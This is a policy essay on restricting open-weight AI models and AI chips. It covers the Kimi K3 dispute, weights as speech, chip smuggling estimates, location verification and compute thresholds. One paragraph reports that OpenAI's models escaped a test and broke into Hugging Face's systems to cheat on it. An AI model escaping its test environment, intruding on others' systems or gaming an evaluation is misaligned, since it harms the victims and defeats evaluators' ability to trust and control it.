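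Restricting access to a hosted model may still delay the spread of its capabilities. Uren cites a report by Britain's AI Security Institute that put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, depending on the measure. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. According to the House committee, Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Blocking foreign access to the best American model might therefore keep similar cyber capabilities from foreign users for about half a year. Software companies could use that time to fix vulnerabilities if they still had access to the model.

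### Licence terms that disappear

Developers often publish weights under a licence that limits what people may do with them. A government could try the same method, for example by requiring each licence to forbid certain uses. Two audits give some idea of how well such terms survive as people copy and reuse models.

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt et al., 2025) examined 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, and 140,000 software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It compared each model's licence with that of the application that used it. In 35.5 percent of these comparisons, the application's developers had dropped restrictive terms by putting their work under a more permissive licence.

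This measures which licence developers declared, not how they used the model. Developers can choose the wrong licence without using the model in a forbidden way, or copy the right one and ignore it. But someone who downloads the application and reads only its licence will not learn of the missing restriction and may unknowingly break it.

A 2026 audit checked 462 artifacts (files such as models and datasets) from leading organisations for the licence text and a copyright notice. Only seven (1.5 percent) had both. Permissive licences commonly require anyone who passes a work on to include both. An owner does not break its own licence by leaving them out, but the omission makes it hard for users to comply when they share the work.

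The audits don't show whether developers know the terms are missing and tolerate it, as copyright owners do with fan videos, or have never checked. Either way, a legal duty that each user must pass on to the next would probably reach only some of the people it was meant to bind. Hosting sites could refuse uploads that lack the right documents, which would be much easier than pursuing users but would not stop anyone from ignoring the terms.

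### The dispute over Kimi K3

K3 ranked near the top of several independent evaluations and cost less to use than comparable American models. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Moonshot denied the accusation. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought Anthropic's Fable 5 had probably appeared too late for K3 to have been distilled from it.

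According to the same article, officials suggested many ways to restrict Chinese models, including emergency economic powers, a ban on government use, warnings from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, disclosure requirements and informal pressure.

On 24 July, Nvidia and other technology companies replied with an open letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights increase competition, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and let many researchers look for flaws. They conceded that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they opposed a ban, arguing that attackers will use advanced AI and that defenders need similarly capable models.

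Hugging Face's recent experience supported this. Uren describes how OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on it. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish it from hacking. The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

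The letter had 179 signatories at first, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later. Many had a commercial interest. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and cloud companies host them. DoorDash, which the House committee was investigating, also signed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, because it sells access to closed models.

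Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a post on the Anthropic website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He worried about authoritarian governments gaining military superiority through AI, and about people using powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would address neither concern, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

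Amodei instead supported chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disagreed with the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that someone might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. He admitted that testing would have to be global to work, and that this would require China's cooperation.

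*Just Security* suggests that Anthropic's approach might spare American and European open models while using unproven claims of distillation to exclude Chinese ones. But it agrees with Amodei about testing, and proposes that the United States admit any model that passes and withdraw it from the market if testers later find a flaw. The government could enforce a withdrawal against cloud companies and large business users, but people who already had the weights could keep running them.

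### Would barring companies be enough?

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, has argued that a rule against companies using or hosting these models would be an effective ban. K3's hardware requirements support his argument. According to The Decoder, K3 is too large for one of Nvidia's standard eight-chip servers and needs more powerful systems whose chips have 288 gigabytes of memory each. Its 1,400 gigabytes of weights would fill almost all the memory of five such chips, leaving little for running the model. Most people who want to use K3 therefore need a host, and a large American host would have too much to lose by openly defying the law.

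In an article on Tech Policy Press, the reporter Tony Peng says a company ban would miss bad actors abroad, who would simply download the weights. "Once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes," he says. The article's response is that opponents of gun control make the same argument when they say only outlaws would have guns. A law that some people evade can still reduce the number of people who have something dangerous.

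How well a ban would work depends largely on its purpose. If Congress wants American businesses to depend less on Chinese suppliers, a ban on companies could achieve most of that, because it would bind those businesses. It would do much less against criminals. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several large South Korean financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House committee, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. An American ban on companies would not have applied to the attacker.

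Some scholars also think that restricting these models would make their use harder to see. Hugging Face could say openly that it had used GLM-5.2, but under a ban, a company in the same position might hide this, or use a product based on a renamed model without asking what the model is. This is hard to test before a ban exists, but the House committee had difficulty tracking lawful use, which suggests that unlawful use would be easy to conceal.

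Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, expected the administration to avoid a ban and instead create regulatory risk around Chinese models through "soft law". The Federal Reserve, for example, could warn banks about possible hidden vulnerabilities without having a strong basis for the warning. He expected this approach to keep regulated companies away without worrying startups so much that they moved to less reputable hosts.

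Ball later said he was predicting this policy, not recommending it. But it-daily's *OpenAI Executive Demands Barriers for Chinese Model Kimi K3* treated it as a demand, and the presidential adviser David Sacks said that "weaponizing regulatory uncertainty" should be "completely unacceptable".

These warnings resemble the letters the FAA sent to drone operators and the State Department sent to programmers, except that Ball's version would not need to be based on a rule. They can work on a bank, which deals with its regulator constantly and has little to gain from an argument. They would have little effect on a small software company, and none on a criminal. They are also hard to challenge in court, because an official who has only expressed concern has not forbidden anything.

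Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. Based on the stages in the table, the strongest candidates are the developer before release, the suppliers of computing power, and the large hosts.

### American policy in late 2026

As of December 2026, the United States had no general ban on open-weight models, Chinese or American. A private company that runs one normally breaks no law, so the widespread use of Chinese models is not tolerated noncompliance. Officials have tried to discourage their use by other means.

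The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations to which Americans may not send controlled goods or technology without a licence. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies, but that the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in mid-October that the government had listed no Chinese open-weight developer over distillation and had no comprehensive policy on it. Zhou thought the government was relying instead on technical defences, limits on government purchases and support for American competitors.

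Putting a developer on the Entity List might not stop Americans from using its models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) says that listing would effectively have banned American companies from accessing the models without a licence. But Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is on the list, and Hugging Face used its model in July and said so publicly. *Just Security* calls it a "puzzling idea" to apply export controls to what American companies obtain from abroad.

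The government's testing programme also leaves out some of the models that are hardest to control. In June President Trump signed an order that gives the government access to certain models in the 30 days before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing people who spoke to American media, reports that the framework of 4 August covers only closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities, and that companies submit them voluntarily. American open-weight models are exempt, although they may face review later if their capabilities increase sharply. Open models need to be tested before release because the company cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded, as it could fix a closed model.

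The House committee's report of November 2026 recommends building an American alternative to Chinese models, finding out which models companies are running, and sharing information about threats. A disclosure requirement would be easier to obey than a ban and would produce the information needed for a ban. But a company may not know, and so could not disclose, which model its software supplier has used.

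### Are model weights speech?

A government that barred an American developer from publishing weights could expect a lawsuit under the First Amendment. In a 2024 comment to the Commerce Department, a coalition of civil-society groups and academics led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned that courts might find that export controls on publishing weights "implicate the First Amendment" and unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue. The coalition cited cases, including *Bernstein*, in which judges treated source code as speech. Without access to weights, researchers also have fewer ways to check one another's findings about how a model works.

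Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, disagrees. In his reading, courts protected source code because programmers write and read it to exchange ideas. Weights are billions of numbers that even a skilled engineer cannot understand without running the model or analysing it by computer. They mainly serve to control a machine, which makes them more like object code, on which the *Bernstein* panel expressed no opinion.

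Supporters of First Amendment protection for model weights can reply that the weights are the clearest possible explanation of a particular model. Rozenshtein answers with an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to teach them how it works, but that does not make padlocks speech. If every object counted as speech because people can learn by examining it, the First Amendment could no longer distinguish speech from conduct.

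He allows that a restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game. In 2024 he thought this possibility mattered little because most people used closed models or reached a model through the cloud. It matters more now that so many companies run open models themselves, though most users could still get what they need through the cloud if a rule left that access alone. He also accepts that someone might publish weights to protest regulation. Even then, the government could win if it had an important reason unrelated to suppressing speech and restricted no more speech than necessary.

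Courts can restrict the distribution of code even when it counts as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment applied to a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs but upheld an order against distributing the program.

Rozenshtein has the better argument about what weights mostly do, but it rests partly on how little people can learn by reading them, which may change as researchers get better at interpreting models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and wants any licensing system for weights to include First Amendment protections regardless of the answer. The *Bernstein* panel objected to licensing without firm deadlines or an appeal to a court. A system with both would be safer from legal challenge, and officials would be less tempted to rely on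 threats they did not want to test before a judge.

### How far the encryption analogy holds

Encryption software and model weights are both files that anyone can copy perfectly, so publishing them once is enough to defeat a rule against spreading them. In both cases, a ban also restricts large companies more than the people regulators are most concerned about. But the encryption rules of the 1990s are an imperfect guide, mainly because far more people could write an encryption program than can train a frontier model.

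In the example of 100 programmers under the encryption controls, somebody was almost certain to publish. If only five developers each have the same 95 percent chance of not publishing, the chance that nobody publishes is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. With 20 developers, it is about 36 percent. A rule against release therefore has a much better chance of working when few developers can break it. But this assumes that all the developers face the same pressure. The US government has little influence over a Chinese company whose own government wants it to publish, and one such company reduces the chance that nobody publishes to zero.

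Large open-weight models also cost more to run than PGP did. PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, so the State Department had no host through which to enforce its rules. A company that wants to run K3 for thousands of customers needs a data centre. According to an article in Lawfare, open weights are useless without other, far more expensive components. This makes hosts and cloud companies better chokepoints for large models than any that officials had in the 1990s.

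Smaller models are more like PGP, because many already run on hardware that an individual can buy. They also improve as developers learn to do more with fewer parameters. If a dangerous capability first appears in a model that needs a data centre and later in one that runs on a desktop, controlling hosts only delays its spread. The delay could still be valuable, but only if a government used it to strengthen defences.

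American AI companies also face stronger foreign competition than American software companies did under the encryption controls of the 1990s. Many foreign customers used American software then, even though the controls had weakened it. In June 2026, customers who lost access to Fable could download GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the next day. Restrictions on American models may therefore drive customers to Chinese developers faster than the encryption controls drove them to foreign software.

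Open models may also differ from encryption in the balance between attack and defence. Encryption mostly protects the person who uses it, and the controls on it left many websites less secure for years. The companies that signed the July letter expect open models to help defenders in the same way, and Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 is a good example from cybersecurity. But that example is weak evidence about biology, where Amodei worries that defences take much longer to build than weapons.

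Moonshot's difficulties show how much hardware still matters. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after launching K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot could give everyone the weights within days, but it did not have enough machines to run the model for everyone who wanted to subscribe.

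## Can rules on chips and computing power be enforced?

A government has a better chance of controlling chips than published model weights, because chips are physical goods and weights can be downloaded. Even so, American export controls have failed to stop large-scale smuggling of AI chips. The best recent estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Governments also set compute thresholds, the amounts of training computation above which developers take on legal duties. These thresholds affect only a few companies, but regulators cannot independently check the figures those companies report.

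### Why chips are easier to control than files

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the case for regulating computing power instead of data, algorithms or finished models. Large training runs need buildings full of machines that draw a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can deny people advanced chips through export controls and licences. Computation can also be counted, so a law can set a numerical threshold. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, which gives officials a small set of chokepoints.

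A partial failure also does less damage than it did with encryption software, because nobody can copy a smuggled chip. A control that stops half of the smuggled shipments therefore halves the smuggled supply.

Rules on chips become hard to enforce once the chips are sold. Nvidia disclosed that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. Ansari points out that export controls assume officials can check who is using a chip, and where, after it is sold. The controls themselves give officials no way to check this.

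### How many chips reached China

On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were taking computers with his company's chips into China. He had long denied this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang maintained Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

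Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) contains the most detailed estimate of how many chips have been diverted. The researchers listed the diversions alleged in indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The 12 cases totaled about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. They then raised it to account for undiscovered cases, with a central guess that about a quarter of all diversion had been discovered. Their median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

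They also made a second estimate, based on how many sellers were active in China and how many chips each sold in a year, which had a median of 700,000 chips. Combining the two estimates gave 660,000, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, measured by peak operations per second. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* notes that this measure ignores memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is. Because a Blackwell chip counts as more than one H100, Epoch AI's 660,000 H100-equivalents correspond to about 466,000 physical chips. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate of "over 450,000" smuggled chips, which is close to Epoch AI's figure when that is also counted in physical chips.

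Epoch AI compares its results with two earlier estimates. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, extrapolated one from known cases. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, made the other.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | about 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 chips | 66,000 to 440,000 |
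| Zakaria | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates agree fairly well but are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model. All depend heavily on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected.

In the median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's. At the high end of the range, they made up most of China's. These estimates exclude Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres, which was generally legal until November 2026.

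### The main cases

In March 2026 prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, on charges of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In April, Epoch AI called it the largest such indictment to date. Prosecutors accuse company employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. The indictment specifies only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, in April and May 2025, but other passages suggest prosecutors think at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did.

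The other large case has not led to a known indictment. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites. American officials are investigating whether the company diverted chips to China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang told the senators that he had learned of an investigation in 2024. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025.

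Super Micro and Megaspeed account for roughly 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list, or 89 percent. If Megaspeed's missing chips are somewhere harmless, the documented total falls by more than a third. Epoch AI's model allows for that possibility, which is one reason its range is wide.

The smaller cases are sometimes better established. A plea deal in the case of a company called Hao Global supports the belief that 1,776 H100s reached China. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that in late November 2026 the Justice and Commerce Departments were still investigating whether buyers of Nvidia chips had illegally sent them on to China, and that Commerce had restricted seven Asian firms.

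### A small bureau and a large trade

BIS, the Commerce Department's export office, enforces the chip controls. In fiscal year 2025 it had a budget of about $191 million and fewer than 600 staff, who also licensed and policed exports of many other goods. The hardware in the Super Micro indictment was worth 13 times that budget. The 50,000 chips in dispute at Megaspeed are about 0.7 percent of the 7 million that Nvidia had shipped, so even a large diversion is easy to miss in the sales figures.

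When the government wins, the maximum civil fine is usually twice the value of the transaction, and criminal offenders face up to 20 years in prison. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A smuggler who pays *v* for a shipment therefore gains between 0.5*v* and *v*, and risks a fine of 2*v*. By Becker's condition, the fine deters only if the chance of paying it is above 25 percent for the lower gain and 50 percent for the higher one.

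Epoch AI guesses that a quarter of diversion is discovered, which barely reaches the lower figure, and many people whose conduct is discovered never pay a fine. Prison is probably the stronger deterrent, but only for people whom American prosecutors can arrest, and selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China.

Even so, BIS is not swamped by violators as the record industry was. If a few large buyers are responsible for most of the smuggled chips, a few dozen good investigators could make a big difference. But large schemes are easier to discover, so the known cases may make the trade look more concentrated than it is. In 2024, reporters found 70 to 100 sellers in China, many offering a few dozen chips at a time.

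Better tips could help BIS as much as extra staff would. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers for credible information about export violations, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). The House had not yet acted on it.

Some politicians think the government has tolerated the smuggling. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said one of the main questions was "why our government let him do that", meaning let Huang put profits ahead of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The indictments are hard to reconcile with a decision to leave smugglers alone. The years that passed in the Megaspeed case fit better with slow enforcement by a small agency and a manufacturer that had little commercial reason to look closely at a big customer.

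### Rules that kept changing

The government has also changed its mind several times about which chips China may buy.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts exports of the most advanced chips to China |
| October 2023 | It extends the controls to chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within them |
| April 2025 | It requires a licence for the H20, another chip designed for the Chinese market |
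| July 2025 | It lifts the H20 restriction, and China later limits imports of the chip |
| January 2026 | It begins to consider licences for the more powerful H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | It requires licences for some foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies |

Allen, a policy researcher, testified to the House science committee that officials understood by December 2022 that two of Nvidia's redesigned chips, the A800 and H800, undermined the controls. They did not change the rules until 2023, 12 months after the original version. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China over roughly that period exceeded $9 billion, though nobody outside the company knows how much of this was for the two chips. The sales were legal, so the problem was the rule's design rather than its enforcement.

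Tightening the rules raised the rewards of smuggling. In the about three months when the H20 needed a licence, smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China, according to a Financial Times investigation cited by Epoch AI.

In January 2026 the US Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export Nvidia's H200 chip to China. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first, and an exporter could send China at most half as many as it had shipped to American customers. A separate 25 percent tariff gave the US government a share of the proceeds. That month, China allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy the chip, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China but still earned $2.4 billion in a quarter from less advanced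 chips there, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

The November 2026 rule covers computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, explains that a foreign data centre needs a licence if it supplies companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800 on Commerce's scale for chips, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. The rule took effect on 19 November, but data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply.

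Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). The forecast was made within weeks of the rule. If it is right, the rule could slow Moonshot more than the threat of sanctions did in July.

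A data centre is also easier to police than a chip in transit, because it has an address, an electricity supply and customers under contract, and its operator usually wants to buy more chips from Nvidia. According to the same article by Faisal, Nvidia now requires neoclouds, companies that buy its chips and rent out the computing power, to hand over their customer lists before it allocates chips to them.

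### The Chip Security Act and location checks

The Chip Security Act would make chip companies or their customers help the government locate exported chips. As of 5 December 2026, it was not law. Neither chamber had passed it as a separate bill, and negotiators were preparing to add it to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Chip Security Act* (2025), records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote, but a numbered tally is better evidence. In July, a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill was due to include it, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office.

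On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the plan. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico, which called this "a significant endorsement". Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Both chambers still had to vote on the final text, and the president had to sign it.

Descriptions of what the bill requires also conflict, mostly because they refer to different versions. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate bill would have required location checks built into the chips within 180 days. By July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) directed Commerce to issue standards instead. The version a House committee approved in March 2026 is looser still. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its text, which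 gives Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" and allows the mechanism to be software, hardware or periodic inspections of the buyer's site.

Rehman objects that periodic inspections, unlike some nuclear inspections, need not be a surprise. The timetable is also a problem. If the president signed the March version in December 2026, Commerce, which never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, could take until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

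Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that engineers have already used H100s to demonstrate a way of checking a chip's location from signal delay. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times its reply. Signals travel through fibre-optic cable at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip is at most about 100 kilometres away. Replies to several such computers narrow down the chip's location.

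The location verification method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is precise enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or Beijing, but not which warehouse in a city holds it.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Nvidia's tracking software, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool covers about 100,000 chips so far, and Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start.

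The industry has been less open about whether chips can be tracked. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

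The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a more substantial objection, that a location feature would give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. The weak ciphers left over from the encryption controls are a reason to take this seriously. The objection matters less now that the bill would also accept inspections, but BIS lacks the staff for them.

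Location checks resemble Remote ID for drones, because both require manufacturers to help officials find things they cannot find themselves. Police forces were slow to learn to use the Remote ID signal. Someone at BIS would likewise have to act when a chip stopped responding, and many chips stop for innocent reasons, such as a fault or a move.

### Delay or substitution?

Supporters of the chip controls can accept that some chips are smuggled into China. If smuggled chips supply a third of China's computing power and cost 1.5 to 2 times the normal price, they raise the average price China pays by 17 to 33 percent, assuming it gets the rest at normal prices. The controls hurt Chinese companies more by limiting how much computing power they can buy, as Moonshot's shortage of machines for K3 subscribers suggests.

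Opponents argue that controls push China to build its own industry. A Chinese company that cannot rely on Nvidia has a strong reason to buy from Huawei, and the revenue helps Huawei improve. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Huawei aimed to make 400,000 of its Ascend 910 chips in 2025. The Chinese government has also limited imports of American chips that Washington was willing to approve for export, which suggests that it wants domestic suppliers to have the business. Beijing has denounced the bills in Congress as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

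Which argument is stronger depends on whether Huawei mainly lacks customers or the equipment to make good chips in quantity. Cutting off Nvidia's chips would give Huawei more customers, but that would not help it much for some years if it lacks the equipment. The evidence for 2025 points towards a lack of equipment. Epoch AI found that Huawei's chips had many defects, were spread among many developers, and were too few for the largest training runs. Another bill attached to the defence package, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, which would prolong the shortage if it worked.

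Smuggling weakens both effects. Each Nvidia chip that reaches China reduces the delay, but it also takes a sale from Huawei. A leaky control is therefore less useful than its supporters hope, but it probably also does less to speed up substitution than its opponents expect. Huawei's investors look ten years ahead, however, so a control that seems permanent may encourage them even if many chips get through this year.

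### Counting training computation

Crossing a compute threshold is legal, unlike violating an export control. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, to train it. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. A developer that crosses a threshold takes on extra duties and breaks the law only if it fails to carry them out.

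Engineers estimate training computation (*C*) from the number of parameters in the model (*N*) and the number of tokens, which are words or parts of words, in the training data (*D*):

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

To make a prediction, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

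Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

*C* ≈ 6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵

The model is 20 percent over the European threshold and has used about an eighth of the computation that would make it subject to California's law. To reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ with the same number of parameters, the company would need about 167 trillion tokens. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and *N* then counts only the parameters in use, so a model's advertised size does not show whether it crosses a threshold.

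The same quantity can be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time, and the share of peak speed they achieved in practice. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the company used 10,000 of them for 35 days, which is about 3 million seconds, the result depends on that last share:

| Share of peak speed achieved | Training computation |
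|---|---|
| 30% | 0.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 40% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 50% | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

An outsider who knew how many chips had run, and for how long, still could not tell whether the model was above the European threshold, though the company's engineers would know. If a model were far above or below the threshold, a rough outside estimate would be enough to tell.

The hardware method also shows how strict the November rule on remote access is. A foreign data centre just below the licence limit, with 760 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed, would need more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations.

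### Who checks the company's figure?

Regulators in Europe and the United States have relied on developers to report their own computation. Ansari found that none had an independent technical way to check whether a reported figure was accurate or whether a company had disclosed all its relevant training runs. In the example, a company that counted only 16 trillion of its 20 trillion tokens would report 9.6 × 10²⁴, just under the European line. It might do this dishonestly, or because it believed that some early stage of training did not count.

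New York City's hiring law similarly relies on companies' own judgment. But New York has thousands of employers, while so few companies can afford to train a model near either threshold that the EU's AI Office can question all of them.

Ansari's study rates 20 hardware-related checks by how close they are to being usable. The ones for monitoring computation show how unevenly the technology has developed:

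| Check | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Usable now |
| Software that recognises AI training from patterns of chip and network use | Usable now where the operator cooperates |
| Measuring a site's electricity use | Usable now for rough detection |
| Verifying the identity of large cloud customers | Needs engineering and coordination, but no new research |
| Chips that count their own operations for a regulator | Needs research and development |

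Cloud records are the easiest to use because cloud companies already keep them to bill their customers. They don't cover developers that own their machines, and one company's records don't show a customer's total use across several clouds. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required some cloud reporting. Ansari thinks the order showed that such reporting was workable, though nobody tested how accurate it would be if customers tried to mislead the cloud company.

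Software has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, but researchers have not systematically tested it on operators who are trying to hide what they do. Electricity use is a cruder signal, because other work, such as a climate simulation, can draw power in much the same way as the training of BLOOM, an open language model that used about 150 kilowatts on average. No published study has measured how often electricity monitoring would mistake other work for AI training.

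A chip that reliably counted its own operations would make self-reporting much less important. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and the owner can reach them through the chip's software. One proposal would instead put 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, with fewer than 40,000 transistors per block. Together, the blocks would need at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. They would therefore take up little of the chip, but nobody has demonstrated a working prototype.

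Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such chips, which would then take another four years to become widespread. Counting from the study's publication in April 2026, that would be between late 2031 and 2034. By then chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated enough for a few governments to insist on the feature. Ansari also argues that governance hardware need not be tamper-proof if tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find, as in the verification of nuclear materials.

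### Why a fixed line ages

Training computation for the most advanced models has doubled about every six months. The European and Californian lines differ by a factor of ten, which is about 20 months of growth at that rate. A line that covers two or three companies when legislators choose it may soon cover a dozen, and an agency with a fixed staff then has to supervise models that are no longer exceptional. According to Ansari, one group of researchers has recommended that the EU raise its line to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. The AI Act lets the Commission change the number but has no formula for doing so.

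A fixed threshold may also miss dangerous models over time. As developers find more efficient training methods, they can build a model with the same abilities using less computation, so a dangerous capability that once needed 10²⁶ operations may later appear in a model below both thresholds. Raising the threshold keeps the regulator's workload manageable but makes this problem worse.

A model can also become more capable after training if it does more computation for each answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts or reasons at length. European law and the revoked American order both count only training computation. Ansari would keep the thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models to examine, and add checks on how companies run the models.

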